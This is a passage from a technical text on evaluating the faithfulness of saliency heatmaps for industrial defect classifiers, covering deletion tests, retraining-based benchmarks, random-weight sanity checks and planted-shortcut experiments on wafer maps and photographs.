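The scores on wafer maps would be easier to interpret next to a comparison that ignores the network altogether. Suppose that an expert's outline contains 80% failed dies and the rest of the map contains 10%. A "heatmap" that simply copies the wafer map, with 1 for each failed die and 0 elsewhere, would have an AUC of

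$$0.8 \times 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9) = 0.85$$

This is roughly what the best methods achieved, and it requires no classifier. The proportions are invented, and the real ones would differ between classes. Neither paper reports results for such a copy, so it is unclear how much of an AUC of 0.85 depends on the network and how much on the fact that wafer defects consist of failed dies.

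## Measuring faithfulness by removing pixels

A test of faithfulness has to involve the classifier, because a heatmap that merely copied the failed dies might match an expert's outline as well as the best methods do. The usual test removes pixels in the order the heatmap ranks them and records how the classifier's output changes. If the heatmap is right about which pixels matter, the output should change early.

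### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two such scores in the paper that introduced RISE. For the deletion score, software replaces the highest-ranked pixels with a fixed value such as black, then the next highest, until nothing of the image is left. At each step it records the probability $p$ of the class that the network originally predicted. The deletion AUC is the area under this curve, where $t$ is the share of pixels removed:

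$$\text{deletion AUC} = \int_0^1 p(t)\,dt$$

Suppose two heatmaps rank the pixels of the same image differently, and the software removes the pixels in three equal steps.

| Share removed | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First heatmap | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Second heatmap | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.73 |

The area is the average height of the curve over the three steps, which for the first heatmap is (0.70 + 0.25 + 0.05)/3 = 0.33. The first heatmap counts as more faithful than the second because its top third contained most of what the network needed, while the top two thirds of the second hardly affected the network's output.

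Insertion starts with an empty or blurred image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area under the score curve is better. It tests whether the highlighted pixels are enough on their own, while deletion tests whether the network needs them.

Petsiuk and colleagues wanted scores that do not depend on human opinion. If a network recognises a car by the road under it, a heatmap that highlights the road scores well on the deletion test.

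The scores still depend on what a person chooses to put in place of the removed pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deletion but a blurred image for insertion. They avoided a constant background for insertion because the shape of the added region can itself look like an object. An oval patch, for example, might look like a balloon. They avoided blur for deletion because a good network can often guess a small blurred region from its surroundings, so the predicted probability would hardly fall.

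The lowest possible score also differs between networks. The earlier photograph has half a scratch in segment A, half in segment B and only background in C. One classifier gives "scratch" a probability of 0.9 if at least one half is visible, and a second does so only if both are. Otherwise, each gives 0.1. A correct heatmap ranks A and B above C, so they are removed first, which gives a deletion AUC of 0.50 on the first classifier and 0.23 on the second. Removing the segments in random order gives an average of 0.68 and 0.32. The correct heatmap for the first classifier therefore scores worse than a random order does on the second. A deletion AUC means little unless it is compared with the score of a random order on the same network.

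### Four networks on WM-811K

The most detailed deletion test of wafer-map heatmaps is the audit by Jia and colleagues. They trained two convolutional networks (ResNet18+CBAM and DenseNet121) and two transformers (Swin-Tiny and ViT-Tiny) on labelled maps from WM-811K, resized to 64 × 64 pixels. They trained each network three times from different random starting values (seeds). They tested heatmaps for every trained network on 198 maps, 22 from each of the nine classes, for a total of 594 tests for each of the four networks. In each test, they removed pixels in 20 steps by setting them to 0, the value for background outside the wafer.

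They used Grad-CAM for the first three networks and Attention Rollout for ViT-Tiny. ViT-Tiny cuts the wafer map into 256 patches of 4 × 4 pixels and adds a "class token", an extra set of numbers from which it finally computes the class scores. In each of its 12 layers, every patch and the class token gather information from the others. A table of attention weights, $A$, records how much each one takes from each of the others. Part of the information also skips this exchange and passes straight on. Rollout allows for this by mixing the table half and half with the identity matrix $I$, and then multiplies the results through the layers:

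$$R^{(\ell)} = \left(0.5\,A^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I\right) R^{(\ell-1)}$$

The class token's row in the final table estimates how much each patch contributed to that token, and this row becomes the heatmap. Suppose that in a network with one layer and two patches, the class token's attention weights are 0.2 for itself, 0.6 for the first patch and 0.2 for the second. Rollout changes these to 0.6 for the class token, 0.3 for the first patch and 0.1 for the second, so the first patch is three times as bright as the second. Unlike Grad-CAM, Rollout gives the same heatmap whichever class the engineer asks about.

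The table gives deletion AUCs. The first numeric column averages the three seeds, and the others come from one seed per network.

| Network and its heatmap | Three seeds | One seed | Random order | RISE | Blur instead of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18+CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
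| ViT-Tiny, Rollout | 0.211 | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |

Grad-CAM ranked pixels about as well as a random order on both convolutional networks, and only slightly better on Swin-Tiny. Rollout did far better than random. Removing the tenth of pixels it ranked highest lowered the predicted probability by 0.49 on average, compared with 0.05 for Grad-CAM on ResNet18+CBAM and 0.14 on DenseNet121. Random orders scored nearly the same on all four networks, so the gap is not explained by differences in how sensitive the networks are to missing pixels.

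The most accurate classifiers did not have the most faithful heatmaps. Balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, was about 90% for the convolutional networks and 80% for ViT-Tiny. A weaker classifier might rely on fewer pixels and so be easier to explain. To check this, Jia and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 140 maps that all four networks classified correctly, and the networks ranked in the same order.

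The results were also stable between training runs, with a standard deviation below 0.02 for each network's average. They varied much more between wafers, with standard deviations of 0.23 to 0.29, so the average is a poor guide to the heatmap of any single wafer.

Part of this variation comes from differences between classes. On "none" maps, even Rollout had a deletion AUC of 0.59, and Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 had 0.87. This is expected if the evidence for "none" is the absence of a pattern, because removing dies leaves that evidence in place. On Near-full maps, all four networks scored between 0.15 and 0.20, since almost any removal order removes failed dies early. Rollout was best in every class except Near-full, and its lead was largest for Edge-Ring, where it scored 0.09 and Grad-CAM on ResNet18+CBAM scored 0.76.

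### Blobs in the same corner

Jia and colleagues looked at the heatmaps without the wafer underneath and found that ResNet18+CBAM had produced nearly the same red blob in the upper left corner for all nine classes. DenseNet121's blobs were in other corners and did not follow the defects either. When the heatmap was laid over the wafer, as engineers normally see it, the wafer's pattern showed through and made the explanation seem to depend on the defect.

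The size of the final grid could explain much of this. Jia and colleagues describe the convolutional networks' grids as much coarser than ViT-Tiny's patches. The standard versions of ResNet18 and DenseNet121 shrink each side of the image 32-fold, as Swin-Tiny does, so unless the audit changed their early layers, their final grids also have only 2 × 2 cells.

The following account of such a grid's effects is analysis, not a result of the audit. When a pattern covers all four cells about equally, small differences determine which cell is brightest, and rescaling the heatmap to the full range of colours exaggerates them. If one cell is always slightly favoured, for example because of how the network pads the image's edges, the blob appears in the same corner every time.

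A blob in the corner also wastes the first steps of the deletion test. When a 2 × 2 map is enlarged with the usual interpolation, its brightest part is a square of 16 × 16 pixels in one corner of the image. If the wafer touches all four sides, about two thirds of that square lies outside the wafer, where the pixels are already 0 and setting them to 0 changes nothing.

Grad-CAM's poor score may therefore be due more to the small images than to the method itself. It could do better on a panel photograph with a 7 × 7 grid. A test would be to average the Rollout and RISE heatmaps over the same four quarters of the image and repeat the deletion test. If their scores then rose to about 0.5, resolution would explain the gap. The cause matters little to an engineer who uses Grad-CAM on 64-pixel wafer maps, because the heatmaps were no better than chance on this test.

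### The native-readout hypothesis

Jia and colleagues offer a broader explanation. Under their native-readout hypothesis, the further an explanation method is from the network's own way of deciding, the less faithful it can be. Rollout is close because it uses attention weights that the network computed while making the prediction. Grad-CAM is further away because it reconstructs importance from gradients, which play no part in the prediction. Jia and colleagues also count resolution as part of this distance.

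They tried to separate these factors by applying three methods to ViT-Tiny:

| Heatmap for ViT-Tiny | Deletion AUC |
|---|---|
| Rollout through all 12 layers | 0.211 |
| Attention weights of the last layer only | 0.367 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 |

The gap between Rollout and Grad-CAM on the convolutional networks is about 0.30. Jia and colleagues attribute 42% of it to using the network's own attention weights (0.492 − 0.367) and 52% to combining all the layers (0.367 − 0.211). They caution that the split depends on the order of the changes.

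Grad-CAM did no better than chance on ViT-Tiny even though the network has a fine grid, which seems to count against resolution as the cause. But the Grad-CAM map the paper shows for this network is blank. If most of the others were blank too, they ranked no pixel above any other and were bound to score about the same as a random order. This could happen because ViT-Tiny computes its class scores from the class token alone, so the gradients for the patches are zero after the last layer. In that case, the experiment shows that Grad-CAM does not suit this network, which is weaker evidence that distance from the decision makes heatmaps less faithful.

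Swin-Tiny is a better test of one part of the hypothesis because it is a transformer that arranges its features in a shrinking grid, as a convolutional network does. Its scores were close to those of the convolutional networks, which supports the claim that the form of the final features matters more than whether a network is a transformer.

RISE is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. It uses nothing from inside the network, so it is as distant as possible by this measure, yet it scored best on all four networks. Jia and colleagues reply that the hypothesis concerns the relative order of methods that read from the network, and that a native method is compatible with a network but not necessarily the best available. This is a weaker claim than a limit on faithfulness.

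### RISE and the deletion test use the same zeros

RISE scored between 0.091 and 0.130, well below Rollout's 0.221. One reason may be that RISE and the deletion test both rely on how the classifier responds to images with some pixels set to 0. RISE sets random parts of the image to 0 and gives high values to the pixels that keep the probability up when they are left intact. The deletion test sets the highest-ranked pixels to 0 and gives better scores to heatmaps that bring the probability down. This explanation is also an interpretation, which the audit neither confirms nor rules out.

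A classifier might recognise scratches correctly on real wafers but have no wafer with a hole in the middle in its training data. If such a hole makes its probability for "scratch" collapse, RISE would give the middle of the wafer high values. The deletion test would remove the middle first, the probability would collapse, and the heatmap would get an excellent score. The heatmap would correctly show how the network responds to holes, but no real wafer has a hole there, and the engineer wants to know how the network recognises scratches.

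However, using zeros in both RISE and the test does not guarantee a good score. On photographs from another dataset, RISE did worse than Grad-CAM although the fill was again zero. There is also some sign that RISE found real evidence on wafer maps. For one Center map, occlusion showed that DenseNet121 was sensitive to the middle of the wafer, while Grad-CAM highlighted the lower left. But occlusion also covers pixels, so it is not a fully independent check. A more convincing test would make the RISE heatmaps with zeros and score them with a different fill.

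### Blur changes the order

Jia and colleagues did change the fill for the other methods, and the ranking changed. When they blurred the removed pixels instead of setting them to 0, the deletion AUC of Rollout rose from 0.221 to 0.693, and Grad-CAM on ResNet18+CBAM now had the best score, 0.559. The networks and heatmaps were the same in both tests.

Blur seems to leave much of the defect in place. If a failed die and all its neighbours have the value 2, replacing that die with the average of its neighbours gives 2 again, so the failure remains. Rollout highlights small patches inside clusters, where this is most likely to happen. Zeros remove the failures, which is why Jia and colleagues prefer them for wafer maps, but they also leave holes in the map. The random order in the table used zeros, so it is unclear whether 0.559 is a good score under blur.

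A third option is to set removed dies to 1, as if they had passed, which keeps the altered maps realistic. But a heatmap that only marks the failed dies would score very well on this test, because removing all the failures leaves a faultless wafer. The test would need that heatmap as a control, along with removal in random order.

For the same reason, deletion scores from different papers are not comparable. Zhuo and colleagues report 0.040 for their method, ABIGX, and 0.236 for plain gradients on a network that classifies four of the defect patterns in WM-811K. The 0.236 does not show that plain gradients and Rollout perform equally well, because the networks, maps and test procedures were different.

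### Photographs from MVTec AD

To see whether the pattern held elsewhere, Jia and colleagues repeated the audit on MVTec AD, a public collection of 5,354 photographs of objects and materials such as metal nuts, transistors and leather. The networks were pretrained on everyday photographs and classified items only as good or defective. The researchers tested 200 defective items with a single seed. Because the collection includes outlines of the defects, they could also measure intersection over union (IoU).

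| Network and its heatmap | Deletion AUC | RISE: deletion AUC | IoU with the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18+CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.133 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.102 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.141 |
| ViT-Tiny, Rollout | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.244 |

The order was almost the reverse of that on wafer maps. Rollout overlapped the defects best but had the worst deletion score of the four, so an inspector who chose heatmaps by their overlap with defects would have picked the one that did worst on the faithfulness test. This is the clearest evidence from industrial images that a heatmap can locate defects well without being faithful to the classifier, although it rests on one training run per network.

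The overlaps are low partly because Jia and colleagues set the cut-off at each heatmap's median, so half of the image counted as highlighted. For a defect that covers 5% of the image, the IoU could then be at most 0.10.

Jia and colleagues think the order changed because the networks had learned different features from everyday photographs. They also tried finer masks for RISE, which did not help. With a 16 × 16 grid of masks, the deletion AUC for ViT-Tiny was 0.989 on a sample of 50 photographs, so the probability of the predicted class barely fell as more of the image was removed.

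The audit did not test another possible explanation for such a high figure. A network that separates good items from defective ones may treat anything unusual as a defect, including the holes the test makes. Removing the real defect would then leave an item that still looks defective to the network. This would affect RISE most, because its masks cover about half of the image at a time. If the network classifies nearly every masked photograph as defective, all the masks have about the same weight, and the heatmap is mostly noise. Networks can mistake removed areas for defects, as Pereira's fabric network did when it reported black segments as stains. Grad-CAM's lower scores show that this did not happen with every pattern of removal. Many factory classifiers separate good products from defective ones, so an engineer should check how the network classifies images of faultless products with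 pixels removed before relying on a deletion score.

### Retraining on the altered images

More generally, an image with a third of its pixels blacked out is unlike anything in the network's training data. If the probability falls, it may be because the evidence is gone or merely because the image is unusual.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be on everyday photographs in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, which shows that most of the information was still there but the original network could not use it.

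Their remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), computes heatmaps for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels, trains new networks from scratch on the altered images and measures their accuracy. If the heatmaps ranked the informative pixels highest, accuracy should drop sharply. By this standard, plain gradients and integrated gradients were no better than ranking pixels at random. Only two methods, both of which combine many noisy heatmaps, clearly beat the random ranking. The experiment required 540 altered datasets, with five networks trained on each.

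Another drawback of ROAR is that it tests a retrained network rather than the one the heatmap explains. The classifier described earlier recognises scratched panels by a faint band from one camera, so a faithful heatmap highlights the band. ROAR removes the band from every photograph, and the new network learns to recognise the scratches instead. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR marks the heatmap as uninformative, even though the heatmap revealed the fault in the classifier that an engineer would want to know about. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant source of the same information is gone. ROAR is therefore unsuitable for finding shortcuts in factory classifiers.

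### Holes that give away the class

Retraining creates a second problem, because the shape of the removed area can itself identify the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) analyses this problem mathematically. Wafer maps are an extreme case. If a perfect heatmap for an Edge-Ring map highlights the ring, setting those pixels to 0 leaves a ring-shaped hole. A retrained network can learn that a ring-shaped hole means Edge-Ring, so its accuracy does not fall and the perfect heatmap gets a bad score.

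Rong and colleagues express this with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask of removed pixels and $x'$ the image after removal and filling. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side is the information about the class that the retrained network can learn, and it determines the score. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information that leaks through the shape of the mask. The third offsets this leak if the shape is hard to recover from the filled image. If the shape is plainly visible, the third term is zero and the whole leak counts against the heatmap. With two equally common classes whose masks have different shapes, the leak is 1 bit, which is enough to identify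 the class.

Their method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), therefore tries to hide which pixels were removed. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its neighbours and adds a little noise. They found that with this fill, retraining changes the results so little that it can be skipped, which saves up to 99% of the computation. The ranking of heatmap methods also depended less on whether the test removed the most or the least important pixels first.

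This fill suits photographs of panels better than wafer maps. On a wafer map, averaging neighbouring dies can produce values such as 1.5, which no die can have. Inside a cluster of failures, it would also restore the failures that the test had removed, as blur does. On a smooth panel, the average of the area around a thin scratch is close to what the panel would look like without the scratch. A large patch of mura would be harder to fill, because its blurred edges make it unclear where the defect ends.

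*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023; new version at a 2026 machine learning workshop) finds that ROAD, like ROAR, still favours blurry heatmaps. A soft Grad-CAM blob might therefore outscore a thin line even if it reflects the network's behaviour no better.

### Fine-tuning on random holes

A third response is to train the network to handle missing pixels before the test. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) does this by fine-tuning a copy of the classifier on images with pixels removed at random. Because the removal does not depend on any heatmap, the locations of the missing pixels cannot reveal the class, and the same copy can be used to test every heatmap method.

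The test then removes no more pixels at a time than the copy's training did. Suppose the training removed up to 10% of the pixels in a 64 × 64 wafer map, or about 410, and the engineer wants to test the top fifth of a heatmap, or about 819. The software removes a random half of the 819, records whether the prediction is still correct, and repeats with other random halves. If the heatmap is faithful, removing these pixels should cause more errors than removing the same number of low-ranked ones.

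Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity by adding more and more random error to a good explanation method, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. F-Fidelity recovered that ranking better than earlier tests did on images, text and time series. The ordinary removal test sometimes rated completely random heatmaps above ones that matched the known answer.

As with ROAR, the network tested differs slightly from the one used in the factory, but fine-tuning changes it less than training from scratch does. A classifier that relied on the camera band would probably still rely on it after fine-tuning, because most of the images with random holes would still contain the band. F-Fidelity is therefore the more promising of the two for finding shortcuts in defect classifiers. Fine-tuning networks as small as those used for WM-811K also takes little compute.

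### Scores that point in different directions

Researchers have not agreed on a standard version of these tests. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, notes that the results depend on the size of the removed pieces, what replaces them, and whether the test tracks the predicted class or the correct one. The last choice matters most when an engineer investigates mistakes. If a network labels an Edge-Loc map "Scratch", the engineer can track the probability of Scratch to see which regions led to the error, or the probability of Edge-Loc to see which regions supported the correct class.

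Papers use the word "deletion" for opposite tests. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) removes the least important pixels first, up to 90% of the image, so a larger area under the curve is better, the reverse of the scoring in Jia and colleagues. A reader who compared the two papers' scores directly would mistake the worst heatmaps for the best.

Common measures of faithfulness differ in more than name. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that they can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. One measure, comprehensiveness, is the drop in probability when the highlighted part is removed, and a large drop is good. Another, sufficiency, is the drop when only the highlighted part remains, and a small drop is good. For example, a heatmap for the classifier that recognises a scratch from either half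 might highlight only the left half. The probability stays at 0.9 whether that half is removed or is the only part kept, so the heatmap has the worst possible comprehensiveness and perfect sufficiency.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that people have to justify their choice of measure by how they will use the explanation. Their example is the letter a US bank sends to explain why it refused credit. In a factory, an engineer who wants to know whether the metal track beside a scratch affected the label needs a removal test that fills the removed area to look like a clean panel. An engineer who wants to crop images before sending them to an inspector needs to know whether the part that is kept is enough.

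### Heatmaps made for the test

Some recent methods search directly for the heatmap with the best score. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) ranks pixels to optimise the areas under the insertion and deletion curves. Its evaluation subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area, and uses two different fills because earlier work had found the scores sensitive to such settings. A high score is weak evidence that such a heatmap is faithful, because the method optimised for that test. A score computed with a fill that was not used in the search would be more informative.

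*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) raises a doubt that applies whichever fill is used. It also optimises the insertion curve directly, but then examines the computation inside the network that produces the score. A network can give a few surviving pixels the same score as the whole image but compute that score differently, which the paper calls pathway rerouting. On an intact panel, for example, a classifier might recognise a scratch by how it cuts across the circuitry. With the circuitry removed, it might instead use the scratch's sharp contrast with the empty background. The insertion score would be high even though the network had used different features in the two images.

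## Tests with scrambled networks and planted cues

A removal test can rank two heatmaps, but it can't show what the correct heatmap would look like. Other tests use cases where researchers know part of the answer. Some replace the network's trained weights with random numbers, which should change a faithful heatmap. Others train a network to rely on a planted cue, which a faithful heatmap should highlight.

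Nearly all the results come from everyday photographs or medical images, and few come from panels, wafers or circuit boards. Khatun and colleagues ran the random-weight test on wafer maps but gave no numbers.

### Heatmaps from random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced the random-weight test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They used Inception v3, which classifies everyday photographs, and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In Inception v3, they randomised the last block of layers first and worked back towards the input in 17 steps, making a new heatmap at each step.

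| Method | Effect of random weights on the heatmap |
|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Clear change |
| Grad-CAM | Clear change |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost none |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost none |
| Integrated gradients | Similar appearance, but scrambled signs |

Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU on the way back to the pixels. Guided Grad-CAM gets its fine detail from this method, so it failed a test that the blurrier Grad-CAM passed.

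A software bug exaggerated part of this result. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed in *When Explanations Lie* that the bug had kept guided backpropagation maps identical even when the early layers were random. In their own test, the maps still did not change when they randomised the last layer, which computes the class scores.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they fitted more than 95% of the training images. Such a network can only memorise the labels, so its heatmaps cannot reflect a real relationship between images and labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit and integrated gradients still showed its outline, so an analyst could easily have accepted these heatmaps as sensible.

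Integrated gradients can show the shape of an object even when the gradients are random, because the method multiplies an average gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline. Wafer maps are an extreme case. With a faultless wafer as the baseline, even a network with random weights produces a heatmap that is blank everywhere except on the failed dies. If the software shows absolute values, a scratch will appear highlighted whether or not the network has learned anything. Showing positive and negative values in different colours would at least expose the random signs.

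### How similar is similar?

*FedXCrop* (2026) confirms the result for Grad-CAM but is less favourable to SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image. It tested both methods on 40 photographs of apple leaves and measured rank correlation, which is 1 if two heatmaps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| Randomised layers | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
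|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| The next four blocks as well | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

In *FedXCrop*, SmoothGrad maps hardly changed when the final decision layers were randomized, although they had changed in the 2018 label test. *FedXCrop* concludes that simple image structure determines much of the SmoothGrad map. In *AgroVisNet* (2026), another study of leaf diseases, Grad-CAM maps became almost uniform after the last layers were randomized.

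The result can also depend on how researchers measure similarity. Suppose three regions have heatmap values of 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9 before randomisation and 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 afterwards. The rank correlation is −1 because the order has reversed. But cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the two lists as vectors, is 0.99 because all the values are positive and close together. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a similar disagreement between measures on medical images. After randomisation, the heatmap built into its network had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, but the two shared only 10.9% of their top tenth of patches, about what chance would give. RISE also had a cosine similarity close to 1.

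A heatmap can pass the test without being faithful. In the wafer-map audit by Jia and colleagues, randomizing the weights would probably have moved the Grad-CAM blobs, so Grad-CAM could have passed even though the blobs did not follow the defects. An engineer should also keep the network fixed and check that the heatmap changes from wafer to wafer.

### Why some relevance maps ignore the last layers

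Sixt and colleagues found that several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) fail the random-weight test too, and they explained why. The z-plus rule, which counts only positive contributions, multiplies the relevance by one matrix per layer:

$$r = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, v$$

Here $v$ contains the score of the chosen class and zeros for the others, and $r$ is the heatmap. Each column of a matrix $Z$ contains the shares of one neuron's relevance that go to its inputs, so no entry is negative.

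Suppose a network has two pixels, two classes and the same matrix in every layer:

$$Z = \begin{bmatrix}0.7 & 0.4\\ 0.3 & 0.6\end{bmatrix}$$

With one layer, the first pixel gets 70% of the relevance if the engineer asks about Scratch (the first column) and 40% for Particle (the second). The two percentages get closer as layers are added.

| Layers | First pixel's share for Scratch | First pixel's share for Particle |
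|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 2 | 61% | 52% |
| 3 | 58.3% | 55.6% |
| 5 | 57.2% | 57.0% |

Each layer mixes the columns using only positive weights, so the results always lie between the columns of the layer before, and the gap shrinks. In the limit, all columns point in the same direction. Such a matrix has rank one and can be written as $c\gamma^{\top}$, where $c$ and $\gamma$ are fixed vectors. Then for any $v$

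$$c\gamma^{\top} v = (\gamma^{\top} v)\,c$$

The bracketed expression is a single number, so the choice of class changes only the heatmap's overall brightness. Software that rescales heatmaps removes that difference.

The theorem requires the matrices to approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Two columns are orthogonal if their neurons share no inputs, as when they cover separate parts of an image. Convolutional layers therefore converge more slowly than fully connected ones, and part of their convergence happens within each location.

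Real networks have a finite number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how far the convergence goes, using 200 images per network. On two standard networks for everyday photographs, the affected methods produced almost the same heatmap for the correct class as for a randomly chosen one. The z-plus rule converged almost completely even in a network with six layers. The alpha-beta rule also converged at its most common setting, which includes some negative contributions.

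Using another rule in the final layers helped only partly. On one network, the class then affected the brightness of each broad region but not the details within it. The histopathology study mentioned earlier used a similar combination of rules.

On a panel, a crisp heatmap line along a scratch may therefore show only that the early layers respond to the scratch's edges. If a photograph contains a scratch and a particle, the z-plus heatmaps for the two classes could both highlight both defects, and so fail to explain why the network chose Scratch. An engineer can check for this by making heatmaps for two classes from the same photograph. If the two heatmaps are nearly identical on many photographs, the method cannot explain the choice between those classes.

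LRP maps do not converge under the simple proportional rule, which keeps negative contributions. DeepLIFT, which also lets positive and negative contributions mix, passed the test too. The KLA patent application uses the proportional rule, so the rank-one result does not apply to its heatmaps. Whether the result applies to the TFT-LCD heatmaps of Lee and colleagues depends on the rules they chose.

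Later work supports the finding but disputes the explanation. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of a network and found a rank correlation of about 1.00 between the maps produced before and after by SplitLRP, a recent variant of LRP. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that such maps represent the input information used in a decision, not a score for each input. If so, it would still be wrong to read a brighter pixel as a more important one.

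### Objections to the random-weight test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images biased the test. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. The correct heatmap for a trained network lies on the digit, but the heatmap for a random network might lie there too, so their similarity reveals little about the method.

They therefore added a rectangle or a circle to some of the pictures and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and both maps differed from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation thus passed the test on these images, though it had failed it before.

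Wafer maps resemble the handwritten digits, because failed dies are often the only structure in them. A fairer test would use maps with two patterns and train the network to classify just one.

However, the result is compatible with that of Sixt and colleagues. The two networks had learned different tasks, so their early layers could differ. A method that used only those layers could then highlight the right object without taking into account the later layers, which determine the final output.

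In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped develop LRP, criticised the random-weight test. They found that guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did badly on it but beat plain gradients and integrated gradients in a test that blurred the highest-ranked regions. They gave two main reasons for the mismatch.

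One problem with the scrambled-network test is that noise scores well. A heatmap of random dots, redrawn each time, does not resemble the previous one, so it gets an excellent score even though it explains nothing. Plain gradients are noisy, which helps them pass.

The other is that random late layers do not erase what the early layers detect. If the early layers don't respond to a smooth part of a panel, the later layers can't either, whatever their weights. Strong signals tend to stay strong. Suppose one group of neurons is ten times as active as another of the same size, and random weights happen to give it a positive total effect on a later neuron. According to their theorem, the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of matching that effect. In networks such as ResNet, connections carry signals past the weights of a layer, so randomising one late layer may barely change the class scores,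 in which case a faithful heatmap should barely change either.

Binder and colleagues agree that explanations should depend on the weights, but they recommend using the test only to check whether randomising the weights changes the heatmap at all, not to rank the methods that pass. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) interprets its own result this way. Its heatmaps for a steering network kept a rank correlation of 0.56 with the originals after full randomisation, and the paper attributes this remaining correlation to the structure of the input.

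These objections explain why a heatmap might keep part of its pattern after the network is scrambled, but not why an intact, trained network would have the same heatmap for two different classes. The comparison between classes is therefore more convincing evidence against the z-plus rule, and it is easier to run.

### Shortcuts that the user does not know about

Tests with planted cues are closer to an engineer's problem of detecting when a classifier relies on a shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs. In one experiment, they added a hospital's tag to all X-rays of children before puberty and trained a network to estimate bone age. They repeated this with a striped pattern and a blurred background.

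To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, the researchers added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the cue if more than 85% of these images switched to the class associated with it. For a normal network, the share had to be below 10%.

The researchers then compared heatmaps using structural similarity, a score for how alike two pictures look. They treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table shows the results for the hospital tag and bone age.

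| Comparison | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network's heatmap and the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network's heatmap and the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| The two networks' heatmaps for images without a tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The shortcut network's heatmaps highlighted the tag, but the normal network's heatmaps matched it almost as well, so a highlighted tag was weak evidence that a network relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

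Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the last row that the heatmaps do not reveal the shortcut to a user who has only images without the tag. That is clear for guided backpropagation, because its heatmaps looked much the same for both networks. The other three scores are low, so those heatmaps did differ, but an engineer normally has no shortcut-free network to compare with, and a difference between two heatmaps does not identify a hospital tag as the cause. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may help to detect unknown shortcuts, again by comparing networks with and without them.

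Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier. Without explanations, the median rating for a network with a shortcut was 4. With SmoothGrad heatmaps it was 3, whether or not the participants knew there might be a shortcut. The only group to reject the network, with a median of 2, had been warned of a possible shortcut and used a method that tests for concepts the user names in advance.

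### Cues that the network has to use

The 85% rule shows that adding the tag is enough to change the prediction, but the network may still use the bones, so a heatmap that highlights both could be correct. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, removed this ambiguity by making the original content useless for prediction.

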